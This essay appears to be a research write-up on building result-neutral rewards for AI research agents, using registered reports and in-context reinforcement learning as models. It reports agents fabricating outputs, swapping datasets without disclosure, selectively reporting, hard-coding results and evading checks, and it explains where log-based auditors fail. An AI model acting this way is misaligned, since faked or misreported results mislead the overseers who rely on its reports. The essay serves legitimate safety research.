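A report can also be wrong even when the analysis behind it is sound. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), researchers told two agents to choose, from several defensible analyses, the result closest to a given hypothesis. Over 20 runs, the share of significant estimates in the expected direction rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, but both changes could be due to chance. The instruction had more effect on the first agent's verdicts about whether the evidence supported the hypothesis. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*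 (2026), two agents had correctly concluded that they couldn't complete an analysis. When prompted to confirm the published findings, they instead invented outputs and filled the gaps with numbers from the original paper.

### Swapping the result

You can check whether a reward is result-neutral by replacing the favourable result of a finished run with an unfavourable one, keeping the method the same, and rewriting the report to be equally accurate about the new result. A result-neutral reward will not change.

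In symbols, let $m$ be the method, $y$ the measured result, $r$ the report and $A(m, y, r)$ the report's accuracy. A reward $R$ is result-neutral if

$$\mathbb{E}[R(m, y, r)] = \mathbb{E}[R(m, y', r')] \quad \text{whenever} \quad A(m, y, r) = A(m, y', r')$$

The expectation allows for a grader who makes random mistakes, provided that they fall equally on good and bad news.

Suppose a grader gives 0.3 for a properly tuned baseline and 0.2 for running five seeds of each schedule. It gives another 0.5 if the average loss, the spread and the number of runs in the report match the log. The agent does the experiment properly in all four of these cases:

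| | Measured loss | Reported loss | Method | Match with log | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest failure | 3.32 | 3.32 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Honest success | 3.27 | 3.27 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Faked success | 3.32 | 3.27 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Faked failure | 3.27 | 3.32 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The honest failure and the honest success differ only in the result, and they earn the same reward.

Neutrality isn't enough, because a reward of 1 for every report would also satisfy the definition. The reward must be higher for accurate reports, by enough to outweigh any remaining bias the grader has toward good results. Suppose the grader adds 0.2 for a reported improvement and detects only 40% of mismatches. An agent with a true loss of 3.32 receives 1.0 for reporting it. If it reports 3.27 instead, it receives an average of $0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.0$. The bonus exactly offsets the expected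 penalty for a mismatch, so a slightly larger bonus would reinforce faking.

A grader can also break neutrality by checking some outcomes more strictly than others. If it checks improvements twice and failures once, honestly reported successes will lose more points to the grader's own errors, and the agent will learn to prefer failures. Asking for extra proof of effort only when an experiment fails pushes the agent toward successes instead.

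A grader that rewards accuracy also has to require specific statements, because a vague one like "The schedule may affect the loss" is accurate whatever happened. Agents already write in this evasive way. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that a reviewer of two agent-written papers found the prose so heavily hedged that it often hid what the agent had done.

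Agents can also exaggerate failures. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* covers a study of 936 papers by AI agents. The papers often overstated null findings when reviewers judged only the text. If the loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.01, five runs of each schedule leave an uncertainty of about ±0.015 on the difference. An agent that finds no difference on average can't rule out an improvement of 0.01, so a report that the schedule has no effect should lose points.

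### Blind to results or neutral about them

A reward is blind to results if the grader never uses them, as when an overseer scores a plan before the experiment starts. A blind reward is always neutral, because swapping the result can't change the reward. But a blind grader can't tell whether the report is accurate, because checking accuracy requires comparing the report with what happened.

A neutral reward may use the whole experiment log, including the loss of 3.32. The grader checks the report against the logged loss and gives no credit for a low loss. Hiding the log from an overseer who still reads the report makes matters worse, because the overseer sees the claimed improvement but cannot check it.

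A developer could have an overseer score the method before the run. Afterwards, a simple program would compare the report with the log and return only "match" or "mismatch". That way, nobody who might prefer good results would see them before setting the reward.

### Registered reports

Scientific journals have tried something similar with human researchers. A journal normally decides whether to publish a study after seeing its results. In a registered report, reviewers assess the question and methods before the results exist. If they approve, the journal accepts the study in principle and will publish it whatever the results, as long as the authors carry out the plan and explain any changes. Reviewers then read the finished paper.

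Reviewers don't see the results in the first round, and in the second they should not favour one result over another. The researchers still see their results and can learn from them, but publication no longer depends on whether those results are favourable.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. They took the first hypothesis in each and recorded whether the authors found support for it. Results were positive in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

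It is hard to see how complete and honest reporting could produce 96%. If a fraction $t$ of the hypotheses is true, a study detects a true effect with probability $w$, and 5% of tests of false hypotheses come out positive by chance, the expected share of positive results is

$$t\,w + 0.05\,(1 - t)$$

With $w = 0.8$, the share can't exceed 80% even if every hypothesis is true. A share of 44% would mean about half the hypotheses are true. Scheel, in *Positive result rates in psychology*, points out that psychology studies have notoriously low statistical power ($w$ in this formula), which makes their high success rate even less plausible.

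But selective publication could produce the whole gap of 52 percentage points even if every author reported honestly, so the gap doesn't measure faking by individual authors. Suppose 44% of all studies give positive results and 97% of the negative studies are never published. The share of published studies with positive results would then be $0.44 / (0.44 + 0.03 \times 0.56)$, or about 96%. This is selection on outcomes, like a developer keeping only the successful runs. Scheel and colleagues suggest that the registered format reduced publication bias, the inflation of false positives, or both, but how much each contributed can't be determined from their comparison.

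The registered report format doesn't seem to have lowered the quality of research. Soderberg, Errington and colleagues (2021) had 353 researchers each review a pair of papers, drawn from 29 registered reports in psychology and neuroscience and 57 comparison papers. The Publication Plan's *Are registered reports living up to expectations* (2021) says the registered reports scored higher on all 19 criteria, with the largest lead in the rigour of the methods and analysis. The reviewers considered them as creative and novel as the other papers, according to the Association for Psychological Science.

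O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, built a detailed database that pairs registered reports with closely matched ordinary papers. Syed and Frankenhuis (2025), in *Improving research on developmental psychopathology with Registered Reports*, argue that there is now ample evidence that choosing papers by their results has distorted psychology's literature.

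### How far the comparison holds

Authors who choose to submit a registered report may already be more careful, or may pick the format for a risky hypothesis or a replication they expect to fail. Either would contribute to the differences Scheel, Soderberg and their colleagues found. Matching papers by topic doesn't remove this problem, but randomly assigning studies to a format would. Nosek (2022) proposed such a trial in *NSF Science of Science Proposal*.

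The format doesn't make a scientist's whole career result-neutral, because a striking discovery still brings more citations, invitations and job offers than a well-run experiment that fails. *Registered Reports*, an article in a psychology journal, calls the format only a partial solution and notes that scientific culture offers few incentives to report negative results. A research agent could in principle be rewarded only in a result-neutral way, so neutrality might change its conduct more than it changes human authors' conduct.

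A more serious weakness is that these scientists had spent years being rewarded for findings before they wrote a registered report, and they brought to it whatever skills and bad habits they had picked up. The studies therefore suggest that skilled researchers can work well when one reward for good results is absent, but they don't show that anybody could become skilled without such rewards. The same caution applies when a language model is given a neutral reward after it has already had outcome rewards on other tasks.

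The model was also trained on the literature that Scheel and colleagues sampled, or on similar papers. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) cites preliminary evidence that the shortage of published null results biases AI research systems towards positive findings. A model that learned to write papers from examples in which nearly every hypothesis is supported may favour positive findings before any reward for research has changed its weights.

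A registered report also fixes most of the plan in advance, whereas a research agent is useful partly because it changes course in response to results. An overseer could approve each new experiment before it runs, in effect creating a chain of small registered reports. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* proposes that systems register a short code, called a hash, for each research proposal. The code would no longer match if somebody later altered the proposal.

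*A Society of Researchers* (2026) describes Research City, which has already given AI agents credit in roughly this way. Laboratories of agents compete there for funding. Credit goes to proposals, and a proposal to test a claim can win funding whether or not the claim survives, so a laboratory loses no credit for a negative result. The laboratories' papers include negative results and a failed prediction. But how a result affects a laboratory's reputation depends on what counts as a success in its record, which could bring back the preference for good results. These are early findings from a few rounds, and outside reviewers haven't assessed the papers.

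### Two systems that chose their best results

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, the computer scientist Nihar Shah and two colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tested how two open-source AI research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, treat their results. They gave the systems a problem that couldn't have appeared in the models' training data. Each item was a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determined whether its correct label was "accept" or "reject".

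In one experiment, the researchers secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data, so a system working properly could score no more than about 80% or 70%. In 20 runs, Agent Laboratory exceeded this ceiling once, scoring 71% after testing on only part of the data. In another run, it created its own dataset, and it did not disclose what it had done in the paper from either run.

The AI Scientist v2 cut down or replaced the dataset in five of its 20 runs. All five scores were above the ceiling, and three were 100%. Some of its papers didn't mention the change.

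Neither system trained on the test data, and the researchers found no evidence that either deliberately picked a flattering metric. When they offered two equally valid metrics, Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which one the instructions listed first. In one of the two orders, it reported only the first metric in all 20 runs, including the ten in which that metric made its results look worse.

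The paper covered in NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* reported that the systems used synthetic or partial data without saying so. In Agent Laboratory's logs, the stated reason was faster training or prototyping. NDTV went further and said that the agents had fabricated results when experiments went badly. Using such data without disclosing it still counts as faking when it makes the result look better.

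Another experiment came very close to the swap in the definition of a result-neutral reward. Both systems have an internal scoring step that picks which attempt to develop or report. The researchers took five attempts from each of 20 projects, ranked from best to worst on training, validation and test data alike. They then reversed the test scores and left everything else unchanged. These are the shares of 200 trials in which each system picked the attempt with the best or the worst training and validation scores:

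| | Original test scores | Reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent Laboratory:** best attempt | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| **Agent Laboratory:** worst attempt | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| **The AI Scientist v2:** best attempt | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| **The AI Scientist v2:** worst attempt | 0.0% | 49.0% |

A scoring step that ignored the test results would have made the same choices both times. The bias arises because the systems' developers gave the scoring step access to test results, so it would remain even if the language model had no tendency to cheat. The bias doesn't change any weights by itself, but if a developer trained a model on the chosen attempts, the preference for good test results would become part of the training.

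Both systems date from 2025 and ran on models that are now old. The problem has not gone away with newer models.

### Integrity defects in 114 of 135 papers

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked nine recent agents to write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. The directions and standards came from scientists, nearly all of whom had co-written the original papers from US national laboratories. About half of the tasks were exploratory and had no single score to raise. The instructions stated the rules of conduct in advance, including that every number in a follow-up had to be traceable to a log entry.

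An AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, examined each paper four times along with its code and logs. A paper had to satisfy every integrity criterion to pass, so one wrong description could make it fail. The judge found at least one integrity defect in 114 of the 135 papers. Eleven of GPT-6 Astra's own 15 papers passed, as did six of GPT-5.6 Sol's and four of Claude Opus 5.5's. None of the other six agents' papers passed.

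The following table lists the defects that Lee and colleagues counted. A paper can have several. The last column indicates whether a complete and untampered log would be enough to expose each defect.

| Defect | Papers | Would the log expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Paper and code don't match | 90 | Often, if it records settings such as the number of training steps, but otherwise a grader must read the code |
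| Reported numbers contradict the evidence | 85 | Yes, if the grader traces each number to the right run |
| False claims of completed work | 68 | Yes, because the runs are missing |
| Use of held-out data in development | 23 | Only if the log records which data the agent used and when |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 | Rarely, because the numbers may all be correct |
| Misreported baseline results | 15 | Yes, if the agent ran the baseline itself |
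| Hard-coded results that the paper presents as computed | 2 | No, because the program prints them like any others |

These categories combine errors that make the result look better with errors that don't, so 114 out of 135 isn't a rate of faking. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues went through the judge's individual verdicts, they found many mundane discrepancies. One paper described 400 passes through the training data where the logs recorded 320, and another claimed ten seeds where the agent had run nine. Papers failed 52% of the criteria on whether the text matched the code but only 1% of those on hard-coded values. A result-neutral reward would penalise such errors whether they made the result look better or worse.

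The judge recorded failures on surprisingly few of the criteria about selective reporting, only 5%. Even so, Alfaqeeh and colleagues think the agents' behaviour was closer to the selective, poorly documented reporting in InnovationEval, a study by the research group Epoch AI, than to outright invention. In InnovationEval, agents ran many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection in passing or not at all. Their transcripts show that they knew they were doing this. Once the evaluator removed the selection that broke the rules, little of the claimed improvement remained.

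*Into the Unknown* also faults agents for conduct that a result-neutral reward would not penalize. GPT-5.6 Sol found that its method missed an efficiency target and did worse than the baseline on three new materials. It stopped developing the method and wrote a paper reporting these limitations. Lee and colleagues class this as giving up too early, but an agent rewarded only for accurate reporting would have no reason to continue.

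Some collaborators on *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* had a similar objection to the agents that dropped their marketable claims, arguing that settling on a negative result too soon was rather like reward hacking.

### What checking the log can and cannot catch

The simplest check is to search the agent's files for each number in the paper, but it works badly. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that it accepted 87–95% of the numbers that lacked proper support, since most of them appear somewhere in the files. In one paper, the agent credited its new method with a fidelity of 0.9992 that came from the baseline. Even invented numbers would usually pass, since 88% of the reported values still matched something in the files after the researchers altered them slightly.

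Their own checker also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around it in the result files. Human readers agreed that 78 of 85 certified numbers came from the right source. But the checker certified only about a quarter of the numbers in papers that weren't used to develop it, and more than half of the rest were traceable too. A reward that treated every uncertified number as false would therefore penalize a lot of honest reporting. An agent might also learn to label its files with whatever words would get its claims certified, so the software that runs the experiments, not the agent, should write the log.

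A language model given the same evidence recognised nearly all of the traceable numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted 7. Verdicts on whole papers also depend on the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 papers, it passed 12 on integrity, compared with 6 for the original judge.

Imperfect checks can still make a useful reward if they use more than the paper. Shah's group tested an AI auditor on 200 examples for each of four kinds of flaw, and half of the examples contained the flaw. For the rarer kinds, the researchers inserted the flaw. The auditor flagged 47.0% of the flawed projects and 44.3% of the sound ones when it had only the paper. When it also had the logs and code, it flagged 78.3% of the flawed projects and 30.0% of the sound ones.

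Suppose the reward is 1 for an unflagged paper and 0 for a flagged one, whatever the result, and the agent fakes 5% of the time. With the logs and code, the push on the log-odds of faking is

$$0.0475 \times (0.217 - 0.700) = -0.023$$

With the paper alone, it is $0.0475 \times (0.530 - 0.557) = -0.0013$, about 18 times weaker. The auditor that read only the paper flagged sound projects for leaking test data into training more often than it flagged leaky ones, so training on its verdicts would have reinforced the leaks.

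The same auditor can't rescue an outcome reward, because honest work succeeds only 20% of the time. It would earn $0.2 \times 0.700 = 0.14$ on average, compared with 0.217 for a fake that always looks like a success. (These figures assume that the agent doesn't adapt. An agent under training would probably learn which fakes the auditor misses, as the apple-collecting agent did with its tampering detector.)

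Some faked results can't be caught by comparing the report with the log, because the two match. If the agent edits the evaluation script to print 3.20, both will show 3.20. A badly tuned baseline also produces an accurate log of an unfair comparison, and validation text in the training data lowers the loss, which looks like progress. To catch these problems, the grader has to keep its own copy of the evaluation script, search the training data for test items and judge whether the baseline was tuned fairly. An overseer could judge the baseline before anyone knows the result, because that judgement is about the method.

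A record can also mislead when an agent checks its work against the wrong list. In *Into the Unknown*, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two sizes, but its launch script left out the smaller size. The model then built a completion check from the same script, and the check showed that all 41 runs were finished. Only a comparison with the original plan would have revealed the four missing experiments.

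Rerunning the work catches some of what reading the log misses. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes a system in which a reviewer built on a different family of models reruns each study from its records before the agent revises the paper. Times Higher Education reports that the agents in the study of 936 papers set up a journal whose reviewers ran the code and data and found flaws that reviewers of the text had missed. A rerun can show that a number doesn't follow from the code, but it will repeat any unfair comparison in the original study.

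The hardest case is a choice that the agent would have made differently if the result had been different. Suppose it reruns the new schedule once, but only if the first run fails to beat the baseline. Even if the schedule makes no difference, the agent will beat a single baseline run two times in three. When the first run wins, the log contains one run and an accurate report, and nothing in it shows that the agent would have rerun the schedule after a loss.

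*Inference after coding agents* (2026) measures this habit by replaying the agent and its analysis on random subsets of the data and estimating how much more often the agent selects an analysis when the numbers look favourable. The estimate can then be used to correct the statistics in the agent's report. A developer could try something similar on the learning-rate agent by restarting the episode from just after the first run and showing the agent a loss of 3.32 in some replays and 3.27 in others. If the agent asks for another seed only after 3.32, the grader can count that against its method, even in an episode where the first run succeeded.

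## Where the ability to learn from results within an episode comes from

An agent that reads a loss of 3.32 and decides to move the learning-rate drop is using a skill it must have learned in training. The leading models have already been rewarded for outcomes on other tasks, so a sceptic could object that showing an agent its results without rewarding good ones works only because of that earlier training. If developers removed outcome rewards from all training, the agent would still see its loss curves but might not know how to use them.

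To judge this objection, it helps to see exactly what training has to supply. A very small problem is enough.

### A two-armed bandit by hand

A bandit problem is a repeated choice between options, called arms, whose success rates the agent doesn't know. Each time, the agent sees a result only for the arm it picks. Suppose an agent can make two kinds of change to a training script. Arm A is a change to the learning-rate schedule, and arm B is a change to the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight updates). One arm lowers the loss 60% of the time and the other 20%, but the agent doesn't know which is which.

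If A is the better kind, an attempt at A fails 40% of the time. If B is better, an attempt at A fails 80% of the time. A failure with A therefore halves the odds that A is better. A success with A triples them, since it is three times as likely if A is the better kind. Results with B work the other way round. After $s_A$ successes and $f_A$ failures with A, and $s_B$ and $f_B$ with B, the odds that A is better are

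$$3^{\,s_A - s_B} \times 2^{\,f_B - f_A}$$

Suppose the agent picks each arm with a probability equal to its chance of being the better one, a rule known as Thompson sampling. It might have an episode like this:

| Latest result | Odds that A is better | Chance of picking A next |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 | 50% |
| A fails | 1/2 | 33% |
| B succeeds | 1/6 | 14% |
| B fails | 1/3 | 25% |
| B fails | 2/3 | 40% |
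| B fails | 4/3 | 57% |

The agent shifts towards B and then back to A. The formula stays the same, as an agent's weights would. Only the counts change, and they are in the context.

If A really is the better kind, the agent was unlucky at the start. A fails and B succeeds on their first attempts in 0.4 × 0.2 = 8% of such cases. A greedy agent, which always picks the arm with the best average so far, would then keep choosing B however often it failed, because A's average is 0 and B's stays above 0 after a single success.

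Training had to give the agent some idea of how often each kind of change works, a way to turn results into odds, and a rule for acting on those odds without abandoning an arm after one failure. The agent didn't need to be rewarded for any result in the table. But a person who knew the two success rates supplied the formula, whereas a neural network has to learn something equivalent in training.

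### Reward for a whole series of attempts

In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) used outcome rewards to train a network to learn from results within an episode. The network was recurrent, meaning it carries a memory from one step to the next, and they trained it on randomly generated bandits and other small problems. At each step, it received its previous action and the resulting reward as inputs. It kept its memory through all its attempts at one problem, and the researchers cleared it before the next problem. Training maximised the total reward over all the attempts at a problem.

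Suppose a familiar tweak works 30% of the time, and an unfamiliar one either always works or never does, with a 25% chance that it always works. An agent with one attempt should choose the familiar tweak. With three attempts, it can try the unfamiliar tweak first, repeat it if it works and go back to the familiar one if it doesn't. The expected number of successes is then

$$0.25 \times 3 + 0.75 \times (2 \times 0.3) = 1.2$$

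compared with 0.9 for using the familiar tweak every time. A reward for the whole series therefore reinforces trying the unfamiliar tweak, even though that first attempt usually fails. Nobody has to reward exploration as such. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the need to explore as implicit in the aim of doing well in later attempts.

The trained network did nearly as well as rules that mathematicians designed for bandits, and sometimes better. With 100 choices among ten arms, it averaged 83.5 successes, compared with 77.1 for a greedy rule and 82.8 for the Gittins index, a near-optimal method. With 500 choices among 50 arms, it averaged 438.9, compared with 463.7 for the Gittins index.

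To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate the choices of the Gittins index, without any reward, and it matched the index. So a network can learn to explore without an outcome reward, and in this case it learned better from demonstrations than from reward. But nobody has a formula that could produce such demonstrations for research.

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, applied the same idea to a language model with four billion parameters. The model gets up to three attempts at a task and writes a reflection after each failure. Training credits an attempt with its own reward plus a discounted share of the rewards from later attempts. With their usual discount factor of 0.6, trying the unfamiliar tweak first would be worth 0.71 and playing safe 0.59. Below a factor of about 0.23, playing safe would win.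 These are the success rates after one and three attempts, compared with the best ordinary method, which rewarded each attempt separately:

| Task | Separate rewards: 1 attempt | Separate rewards: 3 attempts | Shared rewards: 1 attempt | Shared rewards: 3 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzles) | 41.6% | 44.1% | 42.4% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper | 52.0% | 55.1% | 44.1% | 74.4% |
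| WebShop (online shopping) | 73.4% | 75.2% | 67.8% | 89.1% |

On MineSweeper and WebShop, the model with shared rewards did worse on the first attempt but much better by the third. Ordinary training had also made the model's attempts more alike, which leaves less to learn from a second try.

MONA removes this kind of credit. An informative experiment that will probably fail and a badly tuned baseline both give up something now for a higher score later, and the policy gradient reinforces both in the same way. Under MONA, the overseer has to recognise in advance that an unfamiliar tweak is worth trying and approve it.

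### Imitating an agent that improves

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, found a way to get the skill by imitation. They ran reinforcement learning on many separate tasks and saved the complete history of each run, from the first blunders to the finished skill. They then trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict the next action in these histories:

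$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

The original agent improves as the history goes on, so to predict its actions well, the transformer has to infer from past results how the agent will improve next. On a new task, the transformer then improves by itself, with its weights fixed. In one environment, the agent had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door. The transformer trained on fewer than 2,000 of about 6,500 possible arrangements and became nearly optimal on arrangements that were mostly new to it.

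This loss contains no reward, but the original agents that produced the data were trained with reward. The exception is the bandit experiment, where the histories came from UCB, a hand-written rule that favours arms the agent has rarely tried. The researchers trained on bandits in which the good arms nearly always had odd numbers, then tested on bandits in which they nearly always had even numbers. The transformer still did nearly as well as UCB, while a network trained by the RL² method did not adapt.

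If reward taught the original agents to tamper, a transformer trained to imitate them can learn to do the same. A history in which an agent tampers more and more as tampering raises its score still shows improvement, at least by that score. A transformer that predicted this history accurately would learn to start tampering once the results showed that tampering raised the score.

The mistakes in the histories were essential. When Laskin and colleagues trained on expert behaviour alone, the transformer mostly failed to learn from its own results. It also needed a context long enough to hold two to four attempts, so that the context included the improvement between them. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), another survey, likewise attributes the value of learning histories to the exploration, failure and feedback they contain alongside success. A developer who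 trains a research agent only on its polished successes may therefore remove the examples that teach it how to respond to a loss of 3.32.

*N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024) notes that the method can require thousands of reinforcement learning runs to produce such histories. It also notes that the ability to adapt in context can fade as training continues and the network comes to rely on what is stored in its weights.

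### Imitating the right answer

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, didn't need an agent that improves. They generated random bandits with five arms and, for each, a record of some choices and results. They trained a transformer, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, to read the record and name the best arm. The researchers knew the right answer because they had created the bandit. If $D$ is the record and $a^\star$ the best arm, the loss for one example is

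$$-\log M_\theta(a^\star \mid D)$$

The record includes the results, but the model is not rewarded for good ones. The label is the same even if the best arm happened to fail every time.

In a new bandit, the transformer started with an empty record, sampled each choice from its predicted probabilities and added the result to the record. It did as well as UCB and Thompson sampling, although nobody had trained it to explore. The hand-worked example shows why. A is the better arm in one out of seven training records that read "A fails, B succeeds". A model that predicts the label as well as possible will therefore give A a probability of 1/7, and sampling from its predictions will pick A 14% of the time, as in the table. Lee and colleagues prove a general version of this, assuming the model fits its training data perfectly.

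This method would also give a research agent no reason to tamper. If some arms came with a faulty meter that always showed success, the label would still be the arm that was actually best, so the model would learn to discount the meter.

The drawback is that someone has to know the right action. When Lee and colleagues instead took the labels from agents trained by reinforcement learning, performance dropped only slightly, but the labels then depended on outcome rewards. In research, nobody knows the best next experiment, but a developer can create an artificial dataset with a known effect and so know which conclusion is correct.

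### What a model can learn from text

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, tested whether an agent could learn to experiment just from recordings of another agent's experiments. They used small systems of five variables, some of which affected others. A hand-written expert first changed each variable in turn and observed the effects, then used what it had found to raise a target variable. A network learned to imitate the expert from recordings in which variable D never affected variable E. The researchers then tested the network on systems in which changing D was the best way to raise E. It ran the experiments, found that D affected E, and used this to get close to the maximum reward.

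In a harder version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered. The network learned to experiment on only those five, even in combinations it had never seen. It received no reward in training, but it needed to run experiments at test time because observing the variables wasn't enough.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict the next word. Given a few examples of experiments with explanations and reasoning, it could apply the strategy to new cases. This is the most direct evidence against the objection, because Chinchilla had received neither outcome rewards nor human ratings. But the examples in the prompt demonstrated how to experiment, and the problems were far simpler than those in real research.

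Ordinary pretraining text contains many results. In debugging threads, people report an error, try a fix and report what happened. During pretraining, a model learns to predict these outcomes like any other text. But people chose what to write down. A published paper leaves out most of the failures, like Laskin and colleagues' expert data, while a long debugging thread is closer to a learning history. A model may therefore learn more from text about what good research looks like than about how to recover when research goes wrong.

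### How well language models explore

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on bandit problems without further training. In the main test, a model had 100 presses to share among five buttons, one of which gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. In five of ten runs with the simplest prompt, GPT-4 never pressed the best button in the second half of the game. A greedy rule fails this way 48% of the time, and the UCB algorithm 2%. With some other prompts, GPT-4 pressed all the buttons about equally until the end, so it never used what it had learned.

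Only GPT-4 explored well, and only when the prompt hinted that it should explore, gave it the number of presses and average payoff for each button, and asked it to reason step by step. In a longer test with 40 runs, replacing the averages with the raw list of results raised the failure rate from 3% to 12%. GPT-4 could evidently use a summary of the results but had trouble making one itself. A research agent with access to a computer can easily keep a table of these counts and averages for its own results.

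*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) found that language models were too greedy and often failed to act on what they knew. On bandits and tic-tac-toe, outcome rewards helped with both problems: reinforcement learning on the models' own reasoning made them explore more and act on their knowledge more often.

More recent models explore better, but their expectations can interfere with exploration. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) gave three models a choice of three arms whose payoffs never varied, so one try of each was enough to find the best. It measured regret on a scale from 0, for always choosing the best arm, to 1, for always choosing the worst. When the arms had meaningless names such as "f4tjo5", Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored 0.15 or 0.16, about the same as the UCB algorithm's 0.15. OLMo-3.1-32B did worse, with 0.29 to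 0.47.

The researchers then named the worst arm "Highest" and the best arm "Lowest". Qwen's regret rose to between 0.71 and 0.90, and OLMo's to between 0.79 and 1.00. Gemini's stayed between 0.17 and 0.27, except on a clothing recommendation task where the misleading names drew on knowledge of the world, and there it reached 0.56. The models also explored more when payoffs were negative, although only the differences between payoffs mattered. Each condition had only ten runs, and none of these models was among the strongest of 2026.

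In research, a method's name is usually informative. An agent that has read about learning-rate schedules should try a well-known one before a random one, and such knowledge is a large part of what pretraining contributes. The risk is that the agent keeps using a famous method after it does poorly in the agent's own experiments, or never tests an obscure one.

None of these three studies isolates the effect of pretraining, because they all tested models that had received further training. They do show that the ability to use results in context is a matter of degree, and that a prompt, a table of averages or a reward can each bring out more of it.

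### From games and code to research

If a developer keeps outcome rewards for games and programming but drops them for research, the skill has to transfer to research. Some of it does transfer, at least between similar tasks. In *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had a language model play ten kinds of game, including twenty questions, Wordle, Battleship and a murder mystery. For each game, they paired the most successful attempt with a worse one and trained the model to prefer the successful one. The model often improved on kinds of game it hadn't trained on. Jiang and colleagues trained a model on four kinds of household task and tested it on two others. On tasks that involved cooling an object, the model succeeded 81.0% of the time with shared rewards, 58.1% with separate rewards and 42.8% without this training.

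Chen and colleagues, whose work on programming showed that wrong tests can mislead a model, also found that a skill can extend to episodes longer than those used in training. They trained models on conversations of at most three rounds, and the models kept improving their programs past the third round when allowed up to eight. On problems from a different collection, accuracy rose by as much as 9.0 percentage points for one model and 6.2 for the other. The models got better at using feedback even though no credit passed between steps.

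Programming suits this method because a bad attempt does little lasting harm, and the next program can still pass every test. Mistakes in research do more lasting harm, because a wasted experiment uses up computing time and an unfair baseline spoils every comparison that relies on it.

None of these three studies tested its models on research, where results are harder to interpret. A program can check whether a Wordle guess is right, but a lower validation loss may come from noise, a data leak or a real improvement. The success of research agents built on general models is indirect evidence that the ability transfers. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 far outscored the human-tuned methods on Anthropic's weak-to-strong problem without any training on that score. But it isn't public how much of its skill came from training on text, how much came from rewards on other tasks, or whether any of those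 tasks were research.

### Doing without outcome rewards

The objection is too strong as a claim about what is possible, because networks have learned to explore without an outcome reward. They learned from the Gittins index, UCB, labels that name the best arm or a hand-written experimenter. The objection is more plausible as a claim about today's best agents, since developers have used outcome rewards on nearly all of them. In the studies by Schmied, Jiang and their colleagues, such rewards made language models noticeably better at learning from results. Nobody has shown that demonstrations and text alone could produce an agent that does research as well as today's best agents.

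A developer can still remove outcome rewards from research and keep them for other tasks. This removes the direct incentive to fake research results, and the agent keeps whatever skill transfers from the other tasks. But bad habits can transfer too, as with the later versions of o3 that sided more with their grader. Reward hacking occurred even in the games, where Tajwar and colleagues had to add a second judge to remove attempts that the game had wrongly marked as successful.

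It therefore matters which outcomes the other training rewards. In Tajwar and colleagues' bandit game, the model tries the arms for a fixed number of turns and then names the best one. Its score depends on whether it names the right arm, not on how often its attempts succeeded. In the two-armed example, an agent that guesses without trying anything is right 50% of the time. After one attempt at A, which succeeds 40% of the time on average, it is right with probability

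$$0.4 \times 0.75 + 0.6 \times 0.67 = 0.7$$

The agent has a reason to experiment and to read the result correctly, but no reason to prefer that the experiment succeed. It also gains nothing by falsifying a measurement, because the program compares the agent's answer with the correct one.

A developer could build research exercises in the same way, by hiding a known effect in some artificial datasets and no effect in others, and rewarding the agent for telling them apart. This reward would be result-neutral and would train the skill directly. The agent would still have an incentive to find the hidden answer by other means, such as reading the program that generated the data. It would also practise only on questions that somebody else had chosen and already knew how to answer.

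## How well agents do research when results are shown but not rewarded

No published study seems to have trained two copies of a research agent, rewarded only one for successful experiments, and compared their research. Si and colleagues at Stanford came closest. They used their automatic testing system both to train a model on the scores and to run a search in which models with fixed weights read the results of earlier ideas and proposed new ones.

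### Search with fixed weights

The system starts with an idea in ordinary language. A language model writes ten versions of the code change in parallel. It gets up to two chances to repair each version that doesn't fit the existing code, and passes on the first that does. A scheduler then finds free GPUs, and a worker program runs the experiment and uploads the scores and logs.

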